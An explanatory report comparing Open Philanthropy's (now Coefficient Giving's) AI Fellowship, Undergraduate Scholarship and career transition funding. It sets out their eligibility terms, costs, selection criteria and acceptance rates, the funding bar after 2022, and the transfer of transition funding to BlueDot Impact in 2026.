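# Open Philanthropy's career transition funding compared with its Undergraduate Scholarship and AI Fellowship

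## What were the three programs, and which still runs?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has run several programs that pay individuals to study or change careers. The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The Undergraduate Scholarship helped international students pay for an undergraduate degree at a short list of American and British universities. Career development and transition funding ("transition funding") paid people at any career stage for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar steps toward careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks. Such risks involve serious worldwide harm, such as from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic.

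As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving no longer takes applications for any of the three programs. The last class of AI Fellows was in 2022, and the last scholarship round was for students entering university in 2024. Career transition funding ran longer than both, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed it to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes career grants on its own terms. Those terms exclude most of the graduate study that the program originally funded.

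### The funder

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The organization became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). According to Coefficient Giving (2025), Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending nearly all of their wealth within their lifetimes, and had given over $4 billion with the organization's help by the time it was renamed.

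Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. The main reason was that advising other donors had become a core part of its work by early 2025, whereas for most of its history it had worked mainly as outside staff for Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds two smaller reasons: outsiders kept confusing the organization with better-known ones, and the word "open" recalled its early practice of publishing notes from nearly every expert conversation, which it dropped as it grew. The organization also turned its program areas into funds that other donors can join. These changes did not end any of the three programs. The AI Fellowship and the scholarship had stopped taking applicants well before, and transition funding continued under the new name for another nine months.

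Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015. For a goal like lowering the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates of single grants less informative, and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. One such goal is finding and supporting people who are, or could become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees," which Open Philanthropy described as the main work of the team that ran transition funding. That team, now called GCR Capacity Building (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and longtermism is the view that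 the far future should weigh heavily in that calculation.

These programs are small compared with the funder's other spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for charitable projects, puts the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving's two main catastrophic-risk funds at $409 million. The five classes of AI Fellows together cost $8.71 million, about 2 percent of that total.

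### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Open Philanthropy funds five classes of AI Fellows, one a year |
| 2020 | It launches early-career funding, mainly for graduate study |
| 2021–22 | First Undergraduate Scholarship round, for entry in 2022 |
| 2022–23 | Second round, for entry in 2023 |
| 2023 (probable) | Early-career funding becomes career development and transition funding, opens to later careers and absorbs the Biosecurity Scholarship |
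| September 14, 2023 | Applications close for the Century Fellowship, a separate program |
| November 17, 2023 and March 31, 2024 | Final US and UK deadlines of the third scholarship round, for entry in 2024 |
| November 18, 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| May 2026 | BlueDot Impact begins assessing transition funding applications jointly with Coefficient Giving |
| September 4, 2026 | Transition funding moves to BlueDot Impact |

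The least certain date is when early-career funding was renamed. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* is the best evidence for 2023, because its guidance for applicants with a September 2023 deadline already uses the new name.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* described the program's purpose as supporting early-career people, primarily through graduate study. When Open Philanthropy announced the new name, it explained that it had already been funding a much wider range of activities and wanted the program's description to match. It expected graduate study to still account for a large fraction of the grants. The new name reflected the inclusion of people later in their careers, and the examples of people the program might now fund included a management consultant looking for a way into the field and a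 professor on a year's sabbatical.

In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy merged the Biosecurity Scholarship, which had been a separate program, into its transition funding, so candidates for the scholarship now had to apply there. It presented the merger as provisional and said it might separate the scholarship again. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* still had the same wording in May 2026.

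### The two programs that ended

Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* describes the scholarship as "permanently closed" and rules out further rounds for anyone entering university in 2025 or later. It gives no reason. Before the closure, the funder had raised its funding bar, the expected value per dollar that an application must reach, and so expected to make significantly fewer awards in the third round than in the second. The higher bar may also be why the program closed, but that is a guess.

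The AI Fellowship ended more quietly. Open Philanthropy's grant list runs from the 2018 class to the 2022 class, with no closing notice or explanation. The amounts don't suggest a planned wind-down either. Open Philanthropy committed $1.245 million to the 2018 class, about $2.3 million each to the 2019 and 2020 classes, and $1 million to the 2021 class, then increased funding to $1.84 million for the final class in 2022.

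No reason is on record for ending the Undergraduate Scholarship or the AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for other changes, but it offered neither as an explanation for ending these programs.

The Century Fellowship was a two-year award for people early in their careers, starting at $100,000 a year, plus seed money for new organizations. Open Philanthropy judged the candidate more than the plan, and fellows could change the plans in their applications as long as they kept working toward the fellowship's goals. When it ended the program, Open Philanthropy wrote that grants that were shorter, tied to specific activities, or both had come to seem better in almost all cases, which made a separate program a less efficient use of staff time. It said the decision was based mainly on considerations specific to this program and had little to do with recent changes in the funding landscape.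 It still thought grants to early-career people could be highly valuable and planned to keep making them through other programs.

That reasoning fits transition funding, which pays for a named activity over a set period. It only partly fits the scholarship and the AI Fellowship, which were long commitments because a degree takes years, but which funded about as specific an activity as a funder could ask for. Also, when the Century Fellowship closed in September 2023, Open Philanthropy was still accepting applications for scholarships that would run for a whole undergraduate degree. If it had turned against long grants in general, it had not yet applied that view to the scholarship.

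The other reason is that the capacity-building team's portfolio had grown, and the team was "often interested in moving our small-grants programs elsewhere, when appropriate" (Rose, 2024). Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* explained why the team would stop funding student groups devoted to effective altruism and pass them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a similar program before 2022. These groups took an unusual amount of effort to fund well, and the Centre knew them better, since it already mentored their organizers and ran retreats for them. Rose called Open Philanthropy "an okay home" for the program and doubted that it could be an excellent one. The move also suited Good Ventures, which wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies.

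At that point, Open Philanthropy kept funding student groups on AI safety itself because there was no obvious organization to take over. It later passed most of this funding to Kairos, an organization that supports such groups, and repeated the argument about small grants. Both times, it said it still valued the groups as much as before.

Those handovers suggest that a program can close for reasons other than poor results. So does another decision Rose announced in the same post, to stop paying stipends to undergraduates who organized student groups. Open Philanthropy had found in its own surveys that the stipends substantively increased organizers' motivation and hours, but also that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Rose called the decision a hard one but gave more weight to the negative views. One commenter, Habryka, objected that the funder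 was choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal.

The small-grants policy does not adequately explain what happened to the scholarship and the AI Fellowship, though. The policy is to find programs a better home, and neither program is known to have moved to one. It also came late. Rose wrote about it in December 2024, eight months after the last scholarship deadline and more than two years after the last AI Fellowship class.

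### Transition funding moves to BlueDot Impact

The policy fits transition funding well. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses, and at least one past recipient of transition funding decided to change careers after taking one. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million for general support over three years. In May 2026, it announced that the two organizations would assess transition funding applications together for several weeks, though Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions. By then BlueDot was also running its own career grants.

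The full handover followed on September 4, according to Manifund, and came with a further grant to support the program. Coefficient Giving now sends applicants to BlueDot's grant programs. Manifund's bulletin is the only source for the date and does not include the funder's reasons, so the link to the small-grants policy is an inference, though an easy one. Coefficient Giving still mentions funding for career development and transition in its 2026 newsletters, but this is only weak evidence that it still offers that funding itself, because the mention is in a stock sentence that also offers scholarships.

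Manifund counted 1,276 BlueDot grants by November 1, 2026, worth $9.15 million in total. Most were small, and nearly all were made that year. Former applicants for transition funding have two main options at BlueDot. Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 and usually take about five days to decide. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes larger awards, from $20,000 to $200,000, for people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has made 84 of these, totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each.

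An applicant who wanted a few months to retrain for AI safety work has lost little in the move and may well get a faster answer. The old program aimed to reply within six weeks, while BlueDot takes about two for its larger grants. Others have lost more:

- BlueDot generally does not fund a master's degree or a PhD, on the view that for most people a degree is not the most direct route to useful work in these fields. It allows exceptions. Open Philanthropy built the program around graduate study in 2020, and on renaming it had not changed its mind about the value of such grants.
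- Transition funding was open to applicants in any country. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, among them China, India, Iran and Russia.
- A Career Transition Grant cannot run alongside a job, even a part-time one.
- The old program would consider any career that might improve the long-term future, although it had a special interest in AI and biological risks. BlueDot confines itself to those two.

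BlueDot's decision about degrees matters most for this comparison because funding degrees was what all three programs had in common. The scholarship and the AI Fellowship had already ended, so transition funding was the last of the three that would pay for a degree. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team still accepts general applications for work that serves its goals and fits no existing program. A student could apply there, but no published guidance indicates how the team would treat a request for tuition.

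The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has also paused its fellowship for the same kind of student. It has supported PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in AI safety and governance since 2021. According to its *Fellowships* page, the institute will take no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program's direction, and it has set no date for a decision. Its last PhD deadline was November 21, 2025.

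## Whom did each program pay, and for what?

The AI Fellowship and the Undergraduate Scholarship each paid for one kind of degree, while career transition funding could be used for a degree or for other purposes. The table gives the terms as they stood near the end of each program.

| | AI Fellowship | Undergraduate Scholarship | Transition funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Current and incoming PhD students | Students about to start a first degree | Any |
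| Nationality | Any | International students only | Any |
| Place of study | Any country | Eight US and three UK universities | Any country |
| Subject | Any topic in AI or machine learning | Any | Anything that helps toward a relevant career |
| Costs covered | Each year: $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, tuition and fees | All or part of the cost of the degree, plus admissions counseling for some | Tuition, living costs and other items in the applicant's budget |
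| Length | Up to five years | The degree | Usually under a year, longer for PhDs |

### Who could apply, and what the money covered

AI Fellows received a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, on top of tuition and fees. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, announced these amounts to a mailing list for women in machine learning. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the same amounts for a 2019 deadline, so the stipend did not rise between 2019 and 2021. Funding lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost, a newsletter for graduate students. A student selected before starting the PhD could therefore get five years of support, and one selected late in the degree much less, although Bergal mentioned possible renewal after the fifth year.

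Open Philanthropy let fellows work on any topic within AI and decide for themselves which research was most valuable. In the 2022 class, Daniel Kunin at Stanford was using tools from physics to model how neural networks learn, while Lauro Langosco at Cambridge worked on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that do what their operators want.

Scholarship recipients could study any subject, but only at certain universities. By the last round, the eligible universities were Chicago, Stanford, Columbia, Pennsylvania, Duke, Caltech, Brown and Berkeley in the United States, and Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College London in Britain. Open Philanthropy ranked American universities itself, based on how selective they were, how strong their students were, and which university students chose when admitted to more than one. For Britain it mostly used national rankings.

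Scholarship applicants had to count as international students for admission and financial aid or, in Britain, not qualify for the lower "home" fees. Coefficient Giving explains that American universities offer international students far fewer scholarships. Most of the listed American universities also practiced need-sensitive admission, so an applicant's inability to pay could count against them. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to announce its American awards early enough for winners to mention them in their applications, which it believed could often meaningfully improve their chances of admission. Students applying only to British universities could wait until they had an offer.

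Award size depended on the family's finances and the strength of the application. Winners going to the United States who met the first deadline also got one-to-one admissions counseling from an outside company, while those going to Britain got an introductory presentation. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for counseling, which would have cost it far less than tuition, for some applicants who narrowly missed a scholarship.

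Transition funding had no standard award. Applicants described what they wanted to do and submitted a budget of up to half a page. Beyond the degrees, internships and independent study already mentioned, the program could pay for postdoctoral positions, online courses and professional certificates. Coefficient Giving's examples of past recipients show how different the grants could be:

- Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, used a grant to quit her job, spend a summer preparing and take a master's degree in machine learning in London.
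- Robi Rahman had four months of part-time self-study and internships while finishing a master's degree at Harvard.
- Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, received living expenses for three to six months of moving into AI safety research. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship, the funder let him drop his original plan and take it.
- Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, spent a year learning AI governance at two research institutes.

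The Undergraduate Scholarship and the AI Fellowship could not have funded Rahman's four months or Abungu's year, since neither person was seeking money for a degree. They could not have funded Souly's master's degree either, because the scholarship was only for undergraduates and the fellowship did not support students below PhD level.

### Money from elsewhere

A funder that cares about a grant's counterfactual difference (what it changes compared with what the recipient would have done without it) has to ask who else would pay. Open Philanthropy applied this test strictly in its career transition funding and Undergraduate Scholarship, but hardly at all in the AI Fellowship.

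For the scholarship, Coefficient Giving applied the test to universities. Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Yale, Amherst, Dartmouth and Bowdoin admit international students regardless of their ability to pay and meet their full financial need, so Coefficient Giving saw less room to help students there. Candidates could apply to those seven, but only if they also applied to a university on the main list. Coefficient Giving allowed for exceptional cases, but only if a university on the main list had also admitted the student.

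In 2023, a reader pointed out that helping students get into the seven generous universities would cost far less than paying their tuition elsewhere. Open Philanthropy replied that its scholars generally knew to apply to such universities and that it left the choice to them. That reply is fair for its own scholars, but it doesn't address talented students who have never heard that Harvard might be free. A small information campaign might have reached many of them.

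Coefficient Giving warned that it might turn down promising applicants for transition funding if they had found equivalent support. It made an exception for support with significant conditions, such as limits on what a graduate student could research or a requirement to teach.

After making a grant, Open Philanthropy asked recipients studying for degrees to report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living costs, including pay for research or teaching assistantships. By default, it did not let two grants cover the same expenses unless the other funder explicitly meant to top up Open Philanthropy's grant. People on non-degree grants had to report new jobs and paid programs. Someone who took a full-time job early would normally return the unused money, and someone who took a temporary paid position would normally pause the grant, for up to six months in total.

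If a recipient took part-time work, the funder extended the grant by one week for every 40 hours worked elsewhere. In its example, a recipient with a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months and loses about a month of study time. They can make it up in a seventh month with no extra money, or stop on the original date and return $5,000.

The AI Fellowship was much less strict about existing funding. Bergal wrote that students who already had funding were welcome to apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them. Open Philanthropy wanted to build a community of researchers as well as support them, and a student with a good stipend could still contribute to it.

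The AI Fellowship was open to a student about to start the second year of a machine learning PhD, even if the university already paid full tuition and a stipend. Over the four remaining years, it would have paid that student $200,000 in stipend and research money, plus tuition. Open Philanthropy might well have refused the same student transition funding, since the degree would go ahead anyway. It could have decided differently if the university's money came from a supervisor's grant for unrelated research, or required many hours of teaching, because then a new grant could free the student to work on AI safety. Even then, the student would normally have had to give up any university money that covered the same costs.

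The fellowship risks paying for a PhD that someone else would have funded. Its value would then have to come from what the student chose to research or whom they met.

### Brown or Zurich?

As soon as Open Philanthropy announced the scholarship in 2021, a commenter objected to its list of universities. The commenter put the cost of a year at Brown at $76,000 and estimated that the same money could cover tuition and living costs for up to four students at ETH Zurich. ETH, a Swiss university then ranked eighth in the world in one league table, charged only about $1,200 a year in tuition. Two years later, another commenter said the price of four years at Harvard could put 50 students through leading universities in Africa. The scholarship generally didn't pay for Harvard, but the private universities on its list cost about as much.

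Open Philanthropy's main reply was that most of the very top universities happen to be in the United States or Britain. It added that studying there opens up careers in the English-speaking world. It understood that ETH taught undergraduates in German, which ruled the university out for the vast majority of likely applicants. But it conceded that including ETH might have been reasonable, and that its list of universities rested on debatable judgments.

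The point about German is a good answer on ETH, but it doesn't apply to cheaper universities that teach in English. For those, the funder's case depends on the first two points. If a place at Brown costs four times as much, it has to add about four times as much to the student's later impact. That is possible if a few people with unusual opportunities account for most of the good a program does, but Open Philanthropy offered no estimate.

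In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire, who led the team behind the scholarship and early-career funding, gave a more general defense of spending freely in 2022. Claire accepted that programs like these tended to achieve less per dollar than some other ways of recruiting people, such as paying advisers at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. But money was plentiful, while advisers' and grantmakers' time was scarce. A scholarship used money directly and needed little of anyone's time.

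This is a reasonable defense of having a scholarship at all, but a weaker defense of the expensive list, because a student in a cheaper country need not take longer to assess. It also depended on money staying plentiful, and by the third round the funding bar had risen. Coefficient Giving reports that in the second round it made five offers to students applying to American universities and two to students applying only to British ones. For the third, its best guess was between zero and two American awards and between two and four British ones. It did not attribute the shift to price, but a higher bar would naturally affect the most expensive places first.

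### One grant or several?

Unlike AI Fellows and undergraduate scholars, most recipients of transition funding could not expect years of support. One critic of Open Philanthropy warned people against relying on its money to make large career changes. The critic argued that such changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities or its concern for its reputation. The critic advised people to negotiate a grant of two or three years or find another funder as a backup, and to discount informal promises of future support.

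A member of the team that ran the program replied that these grants were one-off by default and that most recipients seemed to understand this. Staff sometimes told people doing independent research that renewal was unlikely. Most grants lasted less than a year, though PhD funding was the main exception, and the team member guessed that most recipients found paid work within a year.

Open Philanthropy and the critic largely agree on the facts, and both in effect advise against counting on a second grant. They disagree about how risky the first one is. The critic accepted that much of the funding could sensibly be short, but thought few organizations had the money to hire people for good work in the field, so someone who left a secure job might have to take whatever position came up. Figures to support the guess about paid work would settle much of this, but Open Philanthropy gave none.

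A second grant was possible. According to Coefficient Giving, Abungu received one grant in early 2020 for the year of research and another in late 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge. The second grant paid for a new activity, so it does not show that the funder would extend funding for an existing one.

### What the programs cost

Open Philanthropy published totals for all three programs but a full count of recipients only for the AI Fellowship. The totals cover different periods and are estimates that it revised as tuition bills and exchange rates became clearer.

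| Program | Period | Latest total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fellowship | Classes of 2018–2022 | $8.71 million | 40 |
| Undergraduate Scholarship | 2022 awards | $2.23 million | Not published |
| Early-career funding | 2021 awards | $1.77 million | Not published |
| Early-career funding | 2022 awards | $4.83 million | Not published |
| Transition funding | 2022 to mid-2025 | $7.49 million | Not published |
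| Biosecurity Scholarship | 2022 and 2023 awards | $2.78 million | Not published |

The AI Fellowship averaged about $218,000 per fellow. Five years of stipend and research money would cost $250,000 before tuition, so at least some fellows must have received less than the full package. The average was highest in 2019, at about $291,000 for each of the eight fellows listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). The 2020 class cost almost the same in total but had ten fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020). In 2022 the average fell to about $167,000, partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. In addition, five of the eleven were at European universities, where tuition can be much lower, and one was already in the fifth year of a PhD.

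Good Ventures first reported five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021, but Open Philanthropy later reported four fellows and $1 million. Open Philanthropy revised its scholarship estimate less, from $2.39 million in March 2024 to $2.23 million that August. At the commenter's price for Brown, the lower amount would pay for about seven students over four years. The real number could be higher, since some awards were partial.

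The total for transition funding is the hardest to determine. Open Philanthropy reported $6.73 million for 2022 to 2024 in April 2025, and two months later Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* listed $7.49 million for 2022 to 2025. Two more entries under the program's earlier name, both titled *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, list $1.77 million (Open Philanthropy, 2021) and $4.83 million (Open Philanthropy, 2022). If the entries do not overlap, the program spent about $14.1 million from 2021 to mid-2025. If the newest total already includes the 2022 early-career grants, the figure is about $9.3 million.

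By either figure, transition funding cost more than all five classes of AI Fellows. Both figures understate the program's total cost because they omit its first year and roughly its last fifteen months. They also omit the Open Philanthropy grants for biosecurity scholarships that preceded the merger.

An average per recipient would be more useful for comparing the programs, but there is no sound way to work one out for transition funding. The same program could give one person $30,000 for six months of study and pay for another's PhD, which might cost several times as much.

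## How did each program choose its recipients?

Open Philanthropy chose AI Fellowship and Undergraduate Scholarship recipients mainly by how promising they were. For transition funding, it also judged what applicants planned to do. The AI Fellowship is the only one of the three programs for which it published enough numbers to calculate an acceptance rate, which was below one in twenty.

### People and plans

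Open Philanthropy gave the same four reasons for choosing each class of AI Fellows: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects central to their research. A call for applicants in UCSB GradPost describes the last as an interest in making good outcomes from "transformative AI" more likely. Open Philanthropy thought AI might eventually change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Fellows could work on any topic within AI, so students were not ruled out by the subject of their current research.

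The AI Fellowship's academic standard was high from the start. The seven students Open Philanthropy chose in 2018 included Noam Brown, who had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, a founding member of the AlphaGo project. The 2019 fellows included Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, who had both received best paper awards at a leading machine learning conference. But applicants didn't need a record like that. Michael Janner, another 2018 fellow, was still finishing a bachelor's degree.

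The scholarship's two criteria were exceptional academic merit and an interest in using one's career to do as much good as possible. Applicants did not have to favor any particular cause. When Open Philanthropy launched the program in 2021, a reader asked whether candidates could gauge their chances before starting a long application. Bastian Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that most of the criteria were qualitative and hard to turn into odds. As a rough guide, Stern said candidates had a good chance if their academic record matched those of students who get into these universities and they were "unusually thoughtful" about how to do good, but conceded that the second part was vague.

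The scholarship was conditional on admission to one of the listed universities, which gave Open Philanthropy a check on academic merit. But no outside body tested whether a 17-year-old's wish to do good was sincere or likely to last, so Open Philanthropy had to judge that largely by itself. Applicants who knew the criteria had a strong incentive to express such a wish.

Transition funding had the most specific criteria. Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in people who had engaged deeply with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and who had the skills to contribute substantially. Applicants also had to explain how the funded activity would help them enter a career, and how that career could reduce a catastrophic risk or otherwise improve the long-term future.

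One of the funder's hypothetical applicants wants to go to law school so they can work on government policy. This person would have to show that a law degree leads to government jobs, and also explain what they could do in such a job that would matter for the long-term future.

Coefficient Giving accepted that a plan might be uncertain or even unlikely to work, but it wanted evidence that the applicant had thought about it critically and in reasonable detail. The plan was therefore partly a way to assess the person, which also explains why the funder could let Bryce Cai drop his plan when a better opportunity came up.

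Open Philanthropy put even less weight on plans in its Century Fellowship. It told applicants that it wanted "dedicated and high-aptitude people, not finalized plans," and asked only for a sketch of what they might do.

### What applicants sent in

AI Fellowship applications were due in late October each year, according to calls for applications from 2019 to 2021. In 2021, Bergal gave referees an extra week to send letters of recommendation. Letters suited the criteria well, since a professor who has worked with a student can say more about the student's technical knowledge and reasoning than a transcript shows. Good Ventures dates the 2021 awards to April, about six months after the usual deadline.

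Scholarship applicants submitted their academic records, information about their family's finances, and three essays of about 250 words each. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend no more than two or three hours on the essays. It interviewed finalists and sometimes gave them further assignments. The essays and the interview were its main chance to find out how a candidate thought about doing good.

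The first-round form included detailed financial questions for everyone. A commenter who helped run an effective altruism group in the Philippines estimated that these questions alone could take one to three hours, which most applicants would spend for nothing. Some parents might also be reluctant to tell their children what they earned. The commenter suggested asking for a few figures at first and the rest later. Stern replied that the funder had considered this, but that a second request would slow its decisions and force it to set earlier deadlines.

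By the third round, Open Philanthropy asked for only basic financial information at first and followed up with just the candidates it wanted to consider further. It had also moved the first deadline from October 1 to August 18. Coefficient Giving promised to make allowances for people who applied early, since later applicants had more time to improve their essays and CVs. Otherwise, a careful applicant might have waited until the last deadline and lost weeks of admissions counseling.

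For transition funding, applicants sent a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV of up to two pages, and a transcript. The form also contained a few other questions, but letters of recommendation were not among the listed materials. The funder sometimes held a brief video interview or consulted outside advisers. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it allowed 500 words each for the proposal and the statement. The lower limit saved everyone time but left little room for a reasonably detailed account of a career and its effects on the world.

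People could apply for funding before they knew which degree program would admit them. If all their options, such as several law schools and public policy programs, led to a similar career, they sent a single application. If the options led to clearly different careers, they sent a separate application for each.

Transition funding did not always take applications year-round. Open Philanthropy opened a round in 2021, when the program was still called early-career funding, with a deadline of January 21, 2022. A reader pointed out that economics graduate schools send decisions and funding offers in February and March, so students would have to apply before knowing whether they needed the money. Stern explained that many people apply just before a deadline, and prospective graduate students typically have to accept their places by mid-April. A mid-March deadline would have left about four weeks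 to process the applications.

Open Philanthropy then extended the deadline to June 1 and later removed it. This was a clear improvement because the program might turn down people who had equivalent support elsewhere. Students could now wait to see what a university offered and apply only if it was too little.

BlueDot Impact, whose Career Transition Grants are now the closest equivalent, puts more weight on what applicants have already done. It wants evidence of concrete recent action, such as research, writing or organizing, and not only an intention to enter the field. The application takes about 45 minutes and includes work samples and a list of milestones. BlueDot is less strict about how much difference the grant must make. Applicants need to show that the money would improve their career change, for instance by letting them start sooner or work full-time, but not that the change would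 be impossible without it.

### How hard was it to get in?

| AI Fellowship class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | At most 3.9% |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | At most 4.6% |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | At most 2.6% |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | Unknown |

The first three rates are upper limits because Open Philanthropy gave only a minimum number of applicants for those years. For 2021, Open Philanthropy says it chose four fellows but names five. The table counts five, and with four the rate would be 1.0%.

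Competition became much tougher over these four years. Applications roughly doubled from 2019 to 2020, but Open Philanthropy took only two more fellows. In 2021 it had slightly more applicants than in 2020 and took half as many fellows.

The fellows came from a small number of universities. Of the 41 Open Philanthropy names across the five classes, 12 were at Berkeley and 11 at Stanford, although the program was open to students in any country. Both universities have very strong AI departments and may have supplied a large share of the applicants. Without knowing where the unsuccessful applicants studied, it is impossible to tell whether the selection process favored these two.

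Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of applicants, so the scholarship's acceptance rate can't be calculated. For the first round, it published Stern's very uncertain guess that it would award only a handful of scholarships.

Open Philanthropy published the total amount of its transition funding, but not the number of applicants or recipients. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that open calls on the longtermist side had identified hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects that year, but that figure covers several programs, and transition funding's share of it is unknown. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the funder did report almost 500 applications to a separate call for work that helps people find effective careers, after estimating only a 25 percent chance of getting more than 40.

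The three programs therefore cannot be ranked by how hard they were to get into. Even a full set of acceptance rates would not be enough, because the applicants were so different. A 3 percent rate among machine learning PhD students, who have already passed one demanding selection, would mean something different from 3 percent among everyone considering a career change.

### A bar, not a quota

Stern explained that the scholarship had no minimum or maximum number of places, and that Open Philanthropy intended to fund every application above a certain bar. Transition funding worked the same way.

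A funder that uses a quota decides how many awards to make, so how good an applicant has to be depends on the competition. The alternative is to set a bar and fund everyone who clears it. If ten excellent students apply under a quota of five, five miss out. With a bar, all ten get funding if they clear it, but there may be no awards in a weak year.

A bar suits a program that assesses applications as they arrive, since staff can compare each one with a standard without waiting to see who else applies. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether it used a bar or a quota for the AI Fellowship. It spoke of supporting a "small group," but class sizes varied too much to suggest a strict quota.

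The bar also depends on how much money the funder has. Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and funders associated with it, which had supported similar work, disappeared. With more good projects competing for less money, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants while it worked out how much to raise its bar.

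In early 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* described how staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by the FTX funders, using rough estimates of impact and grantmakers' intuitions. Staff separately estimated how much the organization could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist money to last 20 to 50 years.

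They then divided the ranked grants into tiers and considered the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, for example if a grant did not take too long to investigate. About 40 percent of recent longtermist spending would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70 percent in the top five. Open Philanthropy's best single estimate was that 55 percent would have met the new bar.

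The new bar worked somewhat like a quota, but it limited total spending rather than the number of people in any one program. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that in theory it would be better to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including future ones, and fund those above a set value. But earlier attempts to do this had not produced recommendations that it trusted more than those from its informal methods.

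In mid-2023, Open Philanthropy announced that the scholarship's bar had risen too. It expected to make between two and six awards in the third round, down from seven offers in 2022/23. No final count is on record.

The scholarship's higher bar was very likely connected to the higher general bar, though Open Philanthropy did not explicitly link them. It lists the scholarship under its capacity-building team, whose grants were among those it had paused. The same team ran transition funding, so the bar there probably rose too. The change had little effect on the AI Fellowship, since Open Philanthropy chose the last class in 2022.

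Applicants could not know exactly where the bar was, because Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with past grants its staff knew well and said it could not give much public detail. Several readers asked it to publish the ranked list of grants, which would have helped people starting new projects and shown other donors where the gaps were. Others replied that the public would treat a low rank for one grant as a judgment of the whole organization. Open Philanthropy advised people to apply when in doubt, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances.

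## What was each program meant to achieve, and what is known of the results?

Open Philanthropy hoped each program would increase the number of able people working on catastrophic risks, but the three reached people at very different points in their careers. There is little public evidence of the results. Transition funding has four published success stories, all chosen by the funder, and almost nothing is public about the results of the Undergraduate Scholarship.

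### From grant to effect

The capacity-building team ran both the career transition funding and the scholarship. In 2022, Claire explained that a shortage of willing and able people was holding back most of the long-term projects the team cared about. The team's scholarships and career grants were meant to make useful careers easier to enter and more attractive.

Transition funding was the most direct of the three programs. Recipients had already named a career, and the grant paid for "career capital," the skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful in later jobs. After that, they mainly had to get hired. Contacts could matter as much as study. Bryce Cai's grant, for example, came with a week's visit to Constellation, a Berkeley center that hosts AI safety organizations and researchers.

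The scholarship's route to its goal was much less direct. Open Philanthropy listed it under work to enlarge the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks, but applicants did not have to favor that cause or any other. A scholar who became a development economist in Nairobi could have met both of the program's criteria without joining that community. Open Philanthropy was betting that some altruistic students would come to share its priorities during or after their degrees.

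The AI Fellowship was for people who were already becoming AI researchers, and it tried to influence what they thought about. In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to discuss their work and meet other researchers with similar interests. It wanted a community with a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence." Fellows would then act in the way they thought most likely to make AI turn out well. The program could make a difference only if some fellows decided that AI's long-term effects called for different research, or did better research on those effects than they otherwise would have.

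The fellowship might also have worked through reputation. One forum commenter guessed that it was mostly an attempt to "buy prestige for safety," since a subject gains respect when admired young researchers take it up. Open Philanthropy did not give this as a purpose.

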